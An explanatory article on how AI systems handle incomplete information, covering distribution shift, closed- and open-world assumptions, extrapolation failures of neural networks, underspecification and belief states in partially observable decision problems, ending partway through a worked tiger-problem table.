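# Robustness of AI Systems Under Incomplete Information: Why It Matters for Real-World Deployment, How It Is Tested and How It Is Trained

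## What does it mean for an AI system to act on incomplete information?

An AI system acts on incomplete information when the information it has does not determine which answer or action is right. Nearly every system used outside board games does this. For example, a parked van hides a child from a driverless car. Someone asks a chatbot for a medicine dose without giving the patient's age. A program that reads X-rays receives an image of a disease that doctors had not yet described when its developers collected their data. People deal with such gaps all day, often without noticing, but software handles them unevenly, and a good score on past cases can be a poor predictor of how well it will perform.

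Better engineering narrows the gaps in an AI system's information but does not close them. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) argues that nobody can list every condition on which an action depends, or all of its consequences. For example, a car needs fuel and a charged battery to start, but it also needs there to be no potato in the tail pipe. He argues that a complete model would be undesirable even if it were possible, because a learned model's error rate rises roughly with its complexity divided by the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an enormous amount of data to predict well. On this argument, every AI system acts on a picture of the world that is incomplete and in places wrong.

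### Observation, request and knowledge

Suppose a hospital installs a triage program that sorts arriving patients by how urgently they need a doctor. The program takes in each patient's temperature, pulse and blood pressure, and a sentence or two from the patient describing the complaint. It outputs an urgency level and a likely condition. Its developers trained it on several years of the hospital's records, adjusting it until its outputs matched what doctors had concluded about those patients.

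One morning the thermometer at the desk fails, and the temperature field is left empty. The gap is in the *observation*. The patient has a temperature and the program has a field for it, but nobody measured it. A crude program fills the field with the average temperature of past patients, which amounts to assuming that there is no fever. A more careful program works out the urgency for each plausible temperature and alerts the nurse if the urgency differs between them.

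Sometimes the request itself leaves out necessary information. Suppose a patient in a waiting room types "I haven't felt right since yesterday" to an AI system whose instruments all work. The sentence could describe the effects of a bad night's sleep or the early stage of a stroke. A better thermometer or more training data would not help much. The patient has the missing detail, so the obvious remedy is to ask.

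Now suppose a patient has an infection that first appeared in humans a month ago. All the readings are present and the complaint is precise. The missing information is *knowledge of the world*, because no patient in the old records had this disease. Asking the patient would not help, because the patient does not have this knowledge either. No field is empty, so nothing obvious marks the case as unusual, and the program names the familiar disease that looks most similar. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) gives the same example for medical images, where a conventional classifier (a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories) puts a new disease into one of its known classes.

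Dietterich calls the two ends of this range "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns". The blank temperature is a known unknown. The program's model contains a variable for it, so the program can assign probabilities to its possible values. The new disease is an unknown unknown because the model contains nothing that represents it.

Mohan (2026), in *Perception Beyond the Visible*, divides the gaps that robots face differently, into incomplete evidence (an object hidden behind another, or a future that has not happened yet), incomplete knowledge (kinds of object absent from training) and incomplete reliability (sensors that degrade or disagree). Evidence and reliability both concern the observation. A thermometer that reads two degrees low is a reliability problem, and it may do more harm than a dead one because there is no missing reading to reveal the fault. Mohan has no category for incomplete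 requests, which is natural in work on perception. Dietterich's closest example is a passenger who tells a driverless car "Get to the airport as soon as possible", a command that, taken literally, could mean breaking laws and injuring pedestrians. He classifies it as a misspecified goal, but it can also be read as an incomplete request, since the passenger left out limits that any taxi driver would supply.

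### Robustness, and the assumption that use in the world breaks

*Robustness* means that a system's performance stays within a stated bound when conditions differ from those developers built or trained it for. The hospital might require that the program rate no more than 2 in 100 urgent patients as able to wait, even when any one instrument is out of order. A claim of robustness that names neither the bound nor the change in conditions cannot be checked. Some definitions are wider. Dietterich, in *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, asks that a system remain "safe and successful" despite problems ranging from sensor failures and faulty models to breakdowns in the human team around it.

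Most machine learning assumes that the training cases and the later cases come from the same source, in the same proportions. Performance on past cases is evidence about future ones only if this assumption holds. Suppose the developers set aside a random tenth of the hospital's records and test the program on them. The error rate is a fair estimate for next year's patients if those patients are effectively another random sample from the same population. Dietterich writes the condition as P<sub>train</sub> = P<sub>test</sub>, where these are the probabilities of each kind of case in training and testing, and notes that learning theory gives guarantees only when the two are equal.

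A *distribution shift* is a difference between the statistical make-up of the training data and that of the cases a system meets in use. The two rarely match for long, because the training data stop at some date and new cases keep arriving. For a medical system trained on patient records, the patients may get older because a retirement home opens nearby, or a bad winter may make influenza three times as common. Doctors may also start prescribing a drug that suppresses fever, so that a normal temperature no longer means what it meant in the old records. This last kind of shift is particularly difficult to handle because the same readings now call for a different answer.

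A single case is *out-of-distribution* if the process that generated the training data would rarely or never produce it. The patient with the new infection is one example. The influenza winter is a shift even though every patient in it is of a familiar kind.

*Calibration* is agreement between a system's stated confidence and the share of its answers that prove correct. If the triage program is well calibrated and gives a thousand verdicts with 80% confidence, about 800 of them should be right. A program that is well calibrated on last year's patients may be poorly calibrated on this year's. Mohan observes that perception models given incomplete input often make overconfident errors, which then mislead the robot's planning. *Abstention* is declining to give a definite answer because the information does not support one. The triage program would abstain by passing the patient to a nurse without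 a verdict.

Abstaining at the right moments is difficult, as *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) illustrates. The mix of insects in a stream reveals pollution, but counting them by hand is slow, so Dietterich's group at Oregon State University trained a program to identify them. The group photographed about 100 specimens from each of 54 groups of insects, and the program named the correct group about 90% of the time. Real net samples also contain leaves, twigs and other creatures, and the United States alone has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect. The training method had divided all possible images among the 54 groups, so the program would always classify a leaf as an insect.

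The researchers then added a rule that the program should abstain when its confidence fell below a threshold. With the threshold set so that the two error rates were equal, the program rejected more than 20% of the familiar insects and accepted more than 20% of the unfamiliar ones. Dietterich calls this unacceptably high. The estimate dates from 2011 and newer methods do better, but it shows why low confidence alone is an unreliable sign that something is new.

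### What a missing entry means

How a system acts on incomplete information depends largely on how it treats a missing record. The standard account is *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977; published as a book chapter in 1978), in which the logician Raymond Reiter distinguishes two rules for answering questions from a database. The *closed-world assumption* treats any basic fact that does not follow from the database as false, while the *open-world assumption* treats it as unknown.

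Reiter's example is a flight timetable. If he finds no entry for an Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, he concludes that the flight does not connect those cities. This closed-world rule is sensible, and it saves much writing because an airline leaves far more pairs of cities unconnected than it connects. In a smaller example, Reiter takes four teachers and three students, with four teaching pairs on record, and asks who does not teach student B. The closed-world rule gives the natural answer, which is the two teachers with no entry for B. Under the open-world rule, the answer is nobody, unless someone also records the eight pairs that do not hold.

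The closed-world rule is convenient, but Reiter is explicit that it requires a database with no gaps. In *On Reasoning by Default*, he supposes that nobody knows whether Air Canada flies direct from Vancouver to Chicago. Because the entry is missing, the rule gives the answer "no" when the correct answer is "unknown".

Medical records often fail the condition. An empty allergy list may mean that a doctor asked and the patient has none, or that the patient arrived unconscious, or that the relevant page is at another hospital. If the triage program applies the timetable's rule, it will treat a patient who was never asked as having no penicillin allergy, and the error could kill them. Under the open-world reading, the answer stays unknown until someone provides it. A hospital can regain some of the convenience by recording "asked, none known" as a separate entry, so that a blank means only that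 the information is missing.

The closed-world rule can also produce contradictions. Suppose a record lists an infection only as "bacterial or viral". Neither possibility can be inferred on its own, so the rule declares both false, which contradicts the record. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in a consistent database whose entries never contain such alternatives, but medical notes contain them very often.

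Neither rule is right in general. In a review of Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases*, published under the same title, Imielinski (1999) calls them two equally reasonable ways of interpreting a database. The choice depends on whether somebody has taken responsibility for the list being complete. Classifiers make a related assumption, but about categories rather than facts. A program with 54 possible answers treats that list as complete, whether or not its designers decided that it was.

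### Dietterich's universes

Dietterich gives a way to locate such gaps, in the form of four regions, each normally lying inside the next:

- The *task* is the set of situations that the job itself involves. For the triage program, that is telling urgent patients from those who can wait.
- The *modeled universe* is everything that the system's features and categories can represent: the vital signs, the words of the complaint, the diseases with a code.
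- The *known universe* is what the designer knows. The developers know that recent travel matters to a diagnosis, even if they gave the program no field for it.
- The *possible universe* is everything else that could occur, presumably without limit.

The blank temperature lies within the modeled universe, where the program can handle it using probability. A tropical disease that the developers knew about but left out lies in the known universe, and they can fix the omission by adding a field and collecting data. Last month's infection was only in the possible universe when they built the program. Researchers call this kind of change, which neither the system nor its designers anticipated, *novelty*. Dietterich's examples include COVID-19 in chest X-rays and, for a driverless car, the first Onewheel (a self-balancing board with a single wheel) on the road.

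In what Dietterich calls a narrow system, the modeled universe is no bigger than the task. The insect program is narrow because training gave it only the features needed to tell 54 groups apart. He sees a similar limit in safety engineering, where designers list the known hazards and leave a margin around each. This protects against those hazards but may do little about others. He judges that the modeled universe of large language models, by contrast, nearly coincides with the known universe, although what they have learned may be unreliable. The possible universe still lies outside what they model. A Onewheel would be new to a vision model with similarly broad training, but the model should at least have features that distinguish a Onewheel from a bicycle.

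### How the concern developed

Expert systems, the commercial AI of the 1980s, applied rules that engineers had drawn from human specialists. These systems could do well on cases the rules covered and fail abruptly on cases just outside them, and people in the field called them brittle. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, saw the same fault in software generally. Dietterich quotes him as saying that "almost any error will completely paralyze a typical computer program", whereas a person whose first method fails will try another.

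Dietterich divides the history into three periods. Until about 1984, researchers worked mainly on fully described worlds such as chess, where any uncertainty came from limited computation rather than missing facts. From about 1980, they turned to probability to handle the known unknowns in medical diagnosis and similar applications. He placed the start of the third period, that of the unknown unknowns, in 2016, when he gave his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, printed the following year. This period began because companies and governments were moving AI into cars, surgery, power grids and weapons, and he argued that the technology was not yet robust enough for such uses.

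In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the field's next goal "robust artificial intelligence." He meant systems that reliably apply what they know across a wide range of problems and carry it from one context to another, as one would expect of an ordinary adult. This is much more demanding than staying within a stated bound. He contrasted it with "pointillistic" intelligence, which succeeds in many cases but fails unpredictably in similar ones, as when a vision system recognizes school buses but misses one lying on its side on a snowy road. He thought larger training sets would not be enough without explicit knowledge and internal models of the world. Part of his evidence came from GPT-2, an early text generator that gave seventeen as the number of frogs on a log after two of six had left and three had joined. Such examples are now dated and provide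 only weak evidence about later systems.

In more recent work, systems must adapt to change as well as withstand it. Holder and colleagues reserve the term "open-world AI" for settings in which sudden, unannounced changes degrade an agent's performance, and the agent must detect the change and recover by itself with little time and experience. A programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded much of this work between 2019 and 2023.

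### Missing information and deliberate attack

In computer security, "robustness" also means resistance to someone who is trying to make the system fail. Dietterich lists cyberattack separately from the unmodeled aspects of the world, and the distinction matters for measurement. For accidental faults, such as a broken thermometer, the natural measure is how often the program errs over the cases likely to arise. That measure can miss a weakness to attack, because an attacker studies the program and picks the input on which it does worst. Suppose a patient discovers that one odd phrase always moves people to the front of the queue. That phrase might never occur in ten years of honest complaints, so the program's measured error rate could stay very low until other patients learned the trick.

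The distinction is not always clear. Holder and colleagues count new behaviour by an opponent as a form of novelty, and their example is a style of play devised to defeat strong Go programs. Engineers also use an imaginary adversary as a mathematical device. In robust optimization, which Dietterich describes, the designer looks for the plan that does best when this adversary can change the model's numbers for the worse, up to a fixed total limit. Without the limit, the adversary can create a worst case so bad that the resulting plan is often very poor. The adversary represents the designer's own errors about fuel consumption or travel times, so the method is useful even when nobody is hostile.

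## Why can a system that fits every known case fail on a new one?

A system can fail on a new case even when nobody is attacking it and every sensor works. The usual reason is that many different rules fit the known cases about equally well, and training selects one without any evidence of how these rules behave on other cases.

*Interpolation* is predicting between known cases, and *extrapolation* is predicting beyond the range they cover. Suppose the hospital's triage program learned what a normal pulse is from patients aged 20 to 60. Judging a 45-year-old's pulse is interpolation, because the records include people slightly younger and slightly older. Judging a two-year-old's is extrapolation. Resting pulse changes little over adult life, so a flat line at about 70 beats per minute fits the records well. The correct curve, which is flat for adults and much higher for small children, fits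 them equally well, so the program cannot tell from the records which one is right. If it used the flat line, it would treat a healthy toddler's pulse of 110 as a warning sign.

### One wave, two continuations

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, demonstrate the problem with the sine wave, whose correct continuation is well known. They trained a neural network (layers of simple units with adjustable weights) to predict sin(x) from x. The training cases contained no noise and covered only one full cycle of the wave, from −π to π. Within that range, the network's average error was 0.3% of the wave's average size. On the next cycle, from π to 3π, it was 155.9%, which is worse than the 100% error that answering zero every time would give.

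They then trained an identical network on the same cases, but gave it sin(x) and cos(x) as input instead of x. Its error was 0.3% on both cycles. One of those inputs is the answer itself, but the same pair would work for any wave with period 2π, whatever its height and starting point. The pair therefore supplies the knowledge that the pattern repeats every 2π. For example, it has the same value at x = 9 as at x = 9 − 2π, which is about 2.7 and lies inside the training range. Every point in the second cycle matches a point in that range in this way, so the network can interpolate instead of extrapolating.

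Without that knowledge, other explanations are plausible too. One is the polynomial x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880, which mathematicians use to approximate the sine near zero. Between −π and π, it stays within 0.007 of the wave. At 2π, where the wave is back at 0, the polynomial is about 12, and at 3π it is about 796. Two such explanations are *observationally equivalent* because they fit the available data equally well, within some stated tolerance, but they may disagree elsewhere.

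Outside the window, the network's curve followed neither the wave nor the polynomial and levelled off. When Aguilar and colleagues trained the network on values of the polynomial instead, its error on the second cycle was 154.3% measured against the wave and 100.5% against the polynomial. It had produced almost the same continuation from both sets of data, which suggests that the continuation came from how the network was built and trained.

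Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge a limit to this example. Without noise, the data do distinguish the wave from the polynomial, because the two differ slightly almost everywhere. The network failed anyway. Its remaining error inside the window was larger than the average gap between the two functions, so a fit of that quality could not separate them.

### How much data would settle the matter?

Real measurements are noisy, and noise can hide the difference altogether. Aguilar and colleagues give a bound on how well any method can choose between two explanations, P₁ and P₂, using data from the window alone. It has four ingredients:

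- *n* is the number of measurements, taken at random points in the window.
- *ε* is the size of the gap between P₁ and P₂ in the window. To find it, square the difference at each point, average over the training distribution and take the square root.
- *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise in each measurement. The noise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve).
- *Φ(z)* is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1.645) is 0.95.

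Any method has some probability of choosing correctly when P₁ is true and some probability when P₂ is true. The smaller of these is at most

Φ( √n · ε / 2σ ).

The bound should apply to the smaller of the two success rates, because a method that always answers "P₁" is always right when P₁ is true and always wrong otherwise.

The formula can be understood geometrically. Each explanation predicts a list of n values, which is a point in n-dimensional space. The two points are about √n·ε apart. Noise scatters the actual measurements around the point predicted by the true explanation, by σ in every direction. The best method chooses the point nearer to the measurements, so it errs when noise moves them more than halfway toward the other point, a distance of √n·ε/2. Dividing that distance by σ gives the quantity inside Φ. The rest of the proof shows that choosing the measurement points at random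 does not raise the limit.

With a gap of ε = 0.01, noise of σ = 0.2 and 100 measurements, the quantity inside Φ is 10 × 0.01 / 0.4 = 0.25, and Φ(0.25) is about 0.60. No method can then guarantee more than about 60% accuracy in its worse case, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Reaching 95% requires √n × 0.01 / 0.4 to be at least 1.645, which means at least about 4,330 measurements. The number of measurements needed grows with the square of σ/ε, so halving the gap quadruples it. For the wave and its polynomial, the gap is only about 0.00145, so reaching 95% at the same noise level takes at least about 200,000 measurements.

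The bound applies to every method that uses only data from the window, including *cross-validation*, in which developers repeatedly set aside part of the data and test on it. The cases they set aside come from the same window, so they provide no information about cases outside it.

When √n·ε is large compared with σ, the bound approaches 100% and no longer rules anything out. Enough precise data can decide between two named candidates, but the usual selection methods may still miss the answer. In 300 trials on noise-free sine data, Aguilar and colleagues used cross-validation to choose among four kinds of input, and it selected the periodic one 81.3% of the time. In the other 56 trials it chose a polynomial. When they scored the candidates on a strip just beyond the edge of the training data, the periodic input scored best every time, because the candidates diverge there. If the difference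 between two explanations grows at a rate r past the edge, a strip of width √3·ε/r is enough to make the gap in the strip at least ε. A developer can imitate this by holding back the outermost cases for testing instead of a random tenth, though this only tests the system just outside the training range, not far beyond it.

### Equally accurate models that differ in use

Researchers had documented the same ambiguity in large working systems some years earlier. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Developers often treat these models as interchangeable, but they can behave very differently in use. The 2022 journal version gives examples from computer vision, medical imaging,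 language processing, genomics and clinical risk prediction from patient records. Google Research's summary of the work, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, adds that behaviour in use can vary even between training runs. A hospital could therefore retrain its triage program on the same records, see the same test score, and get a program that treats unusual patients differently.

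Aguilar and colleagues demonstrated this effect on real medical images, using small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. They trained an image network on patches from three of the hospitals to separate tumour from normal tissue, then measured how often it ranked a random tumour patch above a random normal one. On images from the training hospitals, it did so about 99.8% of the time. On images from a hospital left out of training, the average over five training runs was 75.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points across runs.

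Hospitals stain their tissue with different recipes, so the colours differ. Aguilar and colleagues used a physical model of how dyes absorb light to recolour every image as if one reference recipe had produced it. The result on the left-out hospital rose to 98.4%, and the variation between runs almost disappeared. A fixed random recolouring made the result worse, at 63.1%. They present the experiment as support for building in correct knowledge of how the data arise. Their own comparison somewhat weakens that reading, because a cruder adjustment, which standardizes the colour channels of each image separately, reached 98.7% without any model of dyes. The improvement seems to have come from removing the colour difference between hospitals, regardless of the method.

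### What pretrained models bring with them

Many developers now start from a model that somebody else has trained on a large and varied dataset. Such a model might be expected to handle waves without further training. Aguilar and colleagues tested two pretrained models, TabPFN, which predicts missing values in tables, and TimesFM, which forecasts time series. They left the weights of both unchanged and varied only the input.

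| Model | Error on [π, 3π] with plain input | Error on [π, 3π] with sin x and cos x |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained from scratch | 155.9% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | 8.9% | 1.0% |

TabPFN did worse than the small network until the input made the repetition explicit. TimesFM did fairly well without that help, presumably because its training had included many repeating series. But when TimesFM was given values from the polynomial, it continued those as a wave too, with an error of 99.8% against the polynomial's actual values. Pretraining had made it tend to continue such curves as waves, which was right for only one of the two explanations, and the values inside the window did not change that tendency.

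A helpful input is also not always enough. In another experiment, the two possible explanations were x² and 4^(x−1), which agree at x = 1 and x = 2 and stay close in between, but give 100 and 262,144 at x = 10. Taking logarithms of input and output turns x² into a straight line. A straight line fitted to noisy data from the known range then had an error of 3.2% between 2 and 10, while TabPFN with the same logarithms had an error of 85.4%. Logarithms bring the new cases closer to the known range but not inside it, and TabPFN does not predict values beyond those it has seen.

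The same happened with real planets. Kepler's third law gives a planet's orbital period from its distance to its star and the star's mass. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on 1,881 known planets orbiting within half the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and tested them on 481 planets farther out. A network given the untransformed distance and mass had an error of 6.9% on planets like those in training and 79.0% on the distant ones. A straight-line fit to the logarithms had an error of 3.8% on the distant planets and recovered the law's exponents almost exactly (1.493 and −0.493, against 1.5 and −0.5). A network given the same logarithms still had an error of 60.9% on those planets. A model therefore needs inputs that express the regularity and a form that continues it beyond the training data.

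### What a network does where it has no data

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) explain why a network can fail even when given good inputs. Many networks use *rectified linear units*, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. With one input, a network of these units can only compute a line made of straight pieces joined at corners. Training moves the corners to where the data bend. Past the last data point, there are no data to make the line bend, so the final straight piece continues forever.

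Suppose such a network learns x² from cases between −3 and 3. Near x = 3 the curve has a slope of about 6, so beyond that point the network's prediction is close to 6x − 9. At x = 6 this gives 27 instead of 36, and at x = 10 it gives 51 instead of 100. More data inside the range does not help. Rocha and colleagues trained a network of twelve units on x², first with 5 evenly spaced points and then with as many as 150. Its error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of corners in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data improved the placement of the corners, but beyond the last corner the network still continues in a straight line while the parabola keeps getting steeper.

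These networks extrapolate correctly when the true function is made of straight pieces and the data show all of its corners. For example, a network trained on the V-shaped function |x| around its corner continues it with almost no error. Such a network can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but after training on only three of them, it will not produce the other forty-seven.

With sigmoid units, whose output is bounded, the learned parabola flattened out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. With GELU units, common in the transformer networks behind language models, it rose in a straight line in both directions. One such network returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and about 1,180 at x = −200. The right answer is 40,000 for both.

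Errors do not always grow like this. *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously in High Dimensions* (2023) reports that as inputs with many dimensions become more unusual, predictions tend towards a constant, often close to the best single answer one could give without seeing the input. Rocha and colleagues accept this, and limit their claim about runaway errors to networks with unbounded numerical outputs and no layers that rescale internal signals. They add that the constant can be the more dangerous failure because it looks plausible. A triage program that answered "moderate urgency" for every unusual patient would attract less suspicion than one that reported an urgency of 4,000 on a ten-point scale.

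### When extrapolation is provable

Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalizes beyond its training distribution only if its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. This seems right if the model must be exactly correct at any distance. Robustness, though, asks only for errors within a stated bound under stated conditions, and approximations can sometimes achieve that. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, also from September 2026, prove it under the following assumptions:

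- The true function is *holomorphic*, meaning that around every point a convergent power series describes it, for complex as well as ordinary numbers. This must hold over a region that extends far enough beyond the training data, and the function must stay bounded there.
- The training cases spread evenly over a box in which every input runs from −1 to 1.
- The test cases lie in a larger box whose dimensions the designer knows in advance.
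- The designer picks the best-fitting member of a class of polynomials or neural networks constructed for that larger box.

Then, with high probability, the largest error anywhere in the larger box shrinks as a power of the number of training cases, apart from a term that depends on the noise. This holds for any distribution of test cases within the box, even if all of them lie outside the training range. Earlier guarantees usually add a penalty for the distance between the training and test distributions, which no amount of training data removes.

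Assuming that the function is holomorphic makes this possible because it rules out most of the possible continuations before any data arrive, as using sin(x) and cos(x) did for the wave. Two holomorphic functions that agree exactly on an interval agree throughout any connected region that contains the interval and on which both are defined. If they agree only approximately, a bound on their size limits how fast they can separate. The assumption also determines how far a fit can be extended. The function 1/(x + 3) blows up at −3, so a fit to data between −1 and 1 can be extended towards −3 but never past it.

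In experiments, extrapolation worked further from the training data than the theorems guaranteed. For one function of 32 inputs, the theory guaranteed shrinking errors only up to a box 1.343 times as wide as the training box, yet polynomial fits kept improving at 1.6 and 1.8 times the width, without information about the test box. But additional data reduced errors more slowly outside the training range. When Adcock and colleagues trained ordinary networks on a standard formula for the motion of a piston, the error was proportional to the number of cases raised to the power −0.44 inside the training range and −0.21 in a box 1.4 times as wide. Halving the error therefore takes about 5 times as much data inside the range and about 27 times as much in the wider box.

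Adcock and colleagues call holomorphy a strong assumption and note that the networks in their theorems are handcrafted, unlike those in common use. Their results suit simulations of physical processes such as fluid flow, where this kind of smoothness is common. They are of little use for the triage program, because a verdict that jumps from "can wait" to "urgent" at some threshold is not holomorphic.

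### Is every new case extrapolation?

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that extrapolation is the normal condition, not the dangerous exception this discussion has treated it as so far. The paper uses a common geometric definition, under which a new case counts as interpolation if it lies in the *convex hull* of the training cases, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. For points on a sheet of paper, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. The paper argues that in any dataset with more than about 100 dimensions, a new case almost never lies in the hull. A small photograph has thousands of dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel. If image classifiers still work well on new photographs, extrapolation in this sense cannot be what makes systems fail.

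As a simplified example, suppose the hospital has records of 999 patients, with one measurement from each. The probability that a new patient from the same population has the highest or lowest value on record is 2 in 1,000. If the hospital takes 1,000 unrelated measurements, the probability that the new patient is within the recorded range on all of them is 0.998^1,000, or about 14%. The probability of falling inside the hull is lower still, because the hull is much smaller than this box of ranges. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that once the dimensions outnumber the training cases, the hull is completely flat in some directions. A new case then almost never lies in it, so the test becomes useless.

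The objection is correct about the hull, but a case can fall outside the hull without being out-of-distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that in high dimensions a model must extrapolate beyond the hull even if the training and test cases come from the same source. The new patient above, for example, is an ordinary member of the population. Balestriero and colleagues similarly conclude that the usual hull-based definition of extrapolation is a poor indicator of how well a model will generalize.

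How far a new case is from the training data depends on the representation in which the distance is measured. Raw pixels are a bad choice, because two photographs of the same dog may differ in nearly every pixel. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022), Bonnasse-Gahot looked at the activity in the last hidden layer of trained networks, just before the output. After compressing that activity to the few dimensions in which it mainly varies, he found most test cases inside the hull of the training cases. Better models had fewer such dimensions. But the result depends on the compression. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) reports that test images fall well outside the hull even in the 64-dimensional last hidden layer of one standard network. Bonnasse-Gahot also doubts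 that being inside the hull is the relevant criterion.

Another possible measure of distance between cases comes from the training process. A formula that Pedro Domingos published in 2020 expresses a trained network's output on a new case as its output before training plus a sum of corrections, one from each training case. A correction is large if small changes to the network's weights affect its output on the new case and the training case in similar ways. Two inputs that look far apart can be close by this measure, and vice versa. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the formula to the randomized training methods in common use, although its assumptions exclude networks with rectified linear units. The formula describes wrong answers as well as right ones, so closeness by this measure does not guarantee a correct prediction.

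The wave example shows why no choice of representation can give that guarantee by itself. With sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs, every point on the second cycle is as close to the training data as possible, but this helps only if the true function repeats. When the true function was the polynomial, every model that used those inputs had an error of 99.8%, because x = 9 and x = 2.7 give the same inputs but very different polynomial values. A representation makes new cases resemble known ones by discarding differences between them, and some of those differences may matter.

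### Models trained on very broad data

New wording alone is weak evidence that an input will be hard for a large language model. Nearly every paragraph a user types is new, but most are ordinary in the ways that affect the answer. Broad training data leave fewer kinds of input without examples, and they can also lead the model to represent new cases as similar to old ones. We should therefore expect the model to succeed on inputs that look unfamiliar, but this does not show that it would succeed when its representation leaves out something that matters.

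Broad training also has to cover combinations of circumstances. Aguilar and colleagues built an artificial task with several periodic inputs and gave a network the correct representation of each. The network still needed roughly 4 to the power d training cases for d inputs, which is about 65,000 for eight inputs and a billion for fifteen. In a version with four interacting inputs, the network made larger errors outside the training range when it was given the correct representation of only some inputs (between 0.50 and 0.60) than when it was given none (0.35). The exact numbers will not carry over to language, but the results are a reason to doubt that training broadly on each circumstance separately is enough.

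Rocha and colleagues argue that larger networks and more data cannot remove the limits of fitted approximations. Their criterion applies only to the computation that produces the final answer, so a system may avoid these limits by using an approximate network to search for a rule and then applying the rule exactly. A language model that sees the values 1, 4 and 9 for x = 1, 2 and 3 can write a one-line program that squares x. The program will be exact at x = 200, where a network of fitted units was wrong by a factor of more than thirty. The rule is still a guess from limited data, because other rules fit the same values. For example, x² + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also gives 1, 4 and 9, but at x = 4 it gives 22 instead of 16.

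## How should an agent act when it sees only part of the situation?

A network that has learned one continuation of the sine wave predicts only that one, although others fit its data. An *agent*, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, can instead give each of several possibilities a probability and choose the action that does best on average. It can also act to find out which possibility is true, for example by asking the patient a question or by creeping past the parked van until the pavement behind it comes into view.

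### States, observations and beliefs

*Partial observability* means that an agent's observations do not settle the true state of its environment. The standard mathematical description of this situation is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, took it from operations research and set it out for AI researchers, with the example of a robot in an office building whose corridors look alike. A POMDP has six parts:

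- *S* is the set of states that the environment could be in, such as the robot's possible locations.
- *A* is the set of actions.
- *T(s, a, s′)* is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*.
- *R(s, a)* is the reward that the agent can expect at once for taking action *a* in state *s*.
- *Ω* is the set of possible observations.
- *O(s′, a, o)* is the probability of observing *o* after action *a* has led to state *s′*.

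"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the environment got there. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less. If it could always see the state, the problem would be an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), and the best action would depend only on the current state.

A robot that reacts only to its latest observation must do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. To do better, it needs memory. It can keep a *belief state*, which is a probability for each state the environment might be in, given everything observed so far. If the robot computes these probabilities correctly, it does not need to store the rest of its history, which adds no information about where it is now.

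After taking action *a* and observing *o*, the agent replaces its old belief *b* with a new one, *b′*:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ<sub>s</sub> T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The update applies Bayes' rule once per step. The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, before the agent takes the new observation into account. Multiplying by O gives more weight to the states in which that observation was likely. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

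In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot stands on one of four squares in a row. The robot always recognizes the third square, which is the goal, but the other three look identical. A command to move east works 90% of the time and otherwise moves the robot west. If a wall is in the way, the robot stays put. The robot starts by giving each of the three ordinary squares a probability of 1/3, then moves east and does not see the goal. If it had started on the second square, it would probably have reached the goal, so that starting point is now unlikely. The probabilities that it is now on each of the four squares are 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74.

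The robot has seen only identical squares, but it is now fairly confident that it is at the eastern end. It would have recognized the goal, so not seeing the goal is evidence about where the robot is.

### The tiger problem

A now-standard puzzle used by Kaelbling and colleagues shows how a belief state guides action. An agent faces two closed doors. One has a tiger behind it and the other leads to safety, and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The agent can open a door or listen for the tiger. In the version in MIT's *Probabilistic discrete partially observable domains* (2023), a set of course slides, the agent gains 10 points for escaping, loses 100 for meeting the tiger, and loses 1 each time it listens. Listening indicates the correct door 85% of the time, and the tiger does not move while the agent listens.

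Opening a door without listening yields 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45 points on average. Suppose the agent listens once and hears the tiger on the left. The right-hand door is now safe with probability 0.85, but opening it still yields 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average, so the agent should not open it. The agent should not treat the most likely state as certain here, because an error loses 100 points and a success gains only 10. Opening the door breaks even only when the agent is about 91% sure it is safe.

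If a second growl also comes from the left, the probability that the right-hand door is safe rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 97%. A growl from the other side would cancel the first. The belief therefore depends only on how far one side leads in the count:

| Lead of one side | Probability that the other door is safe | Value of opening it, before listening costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 |
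| 1 | 85% | −6.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | +6.7 |
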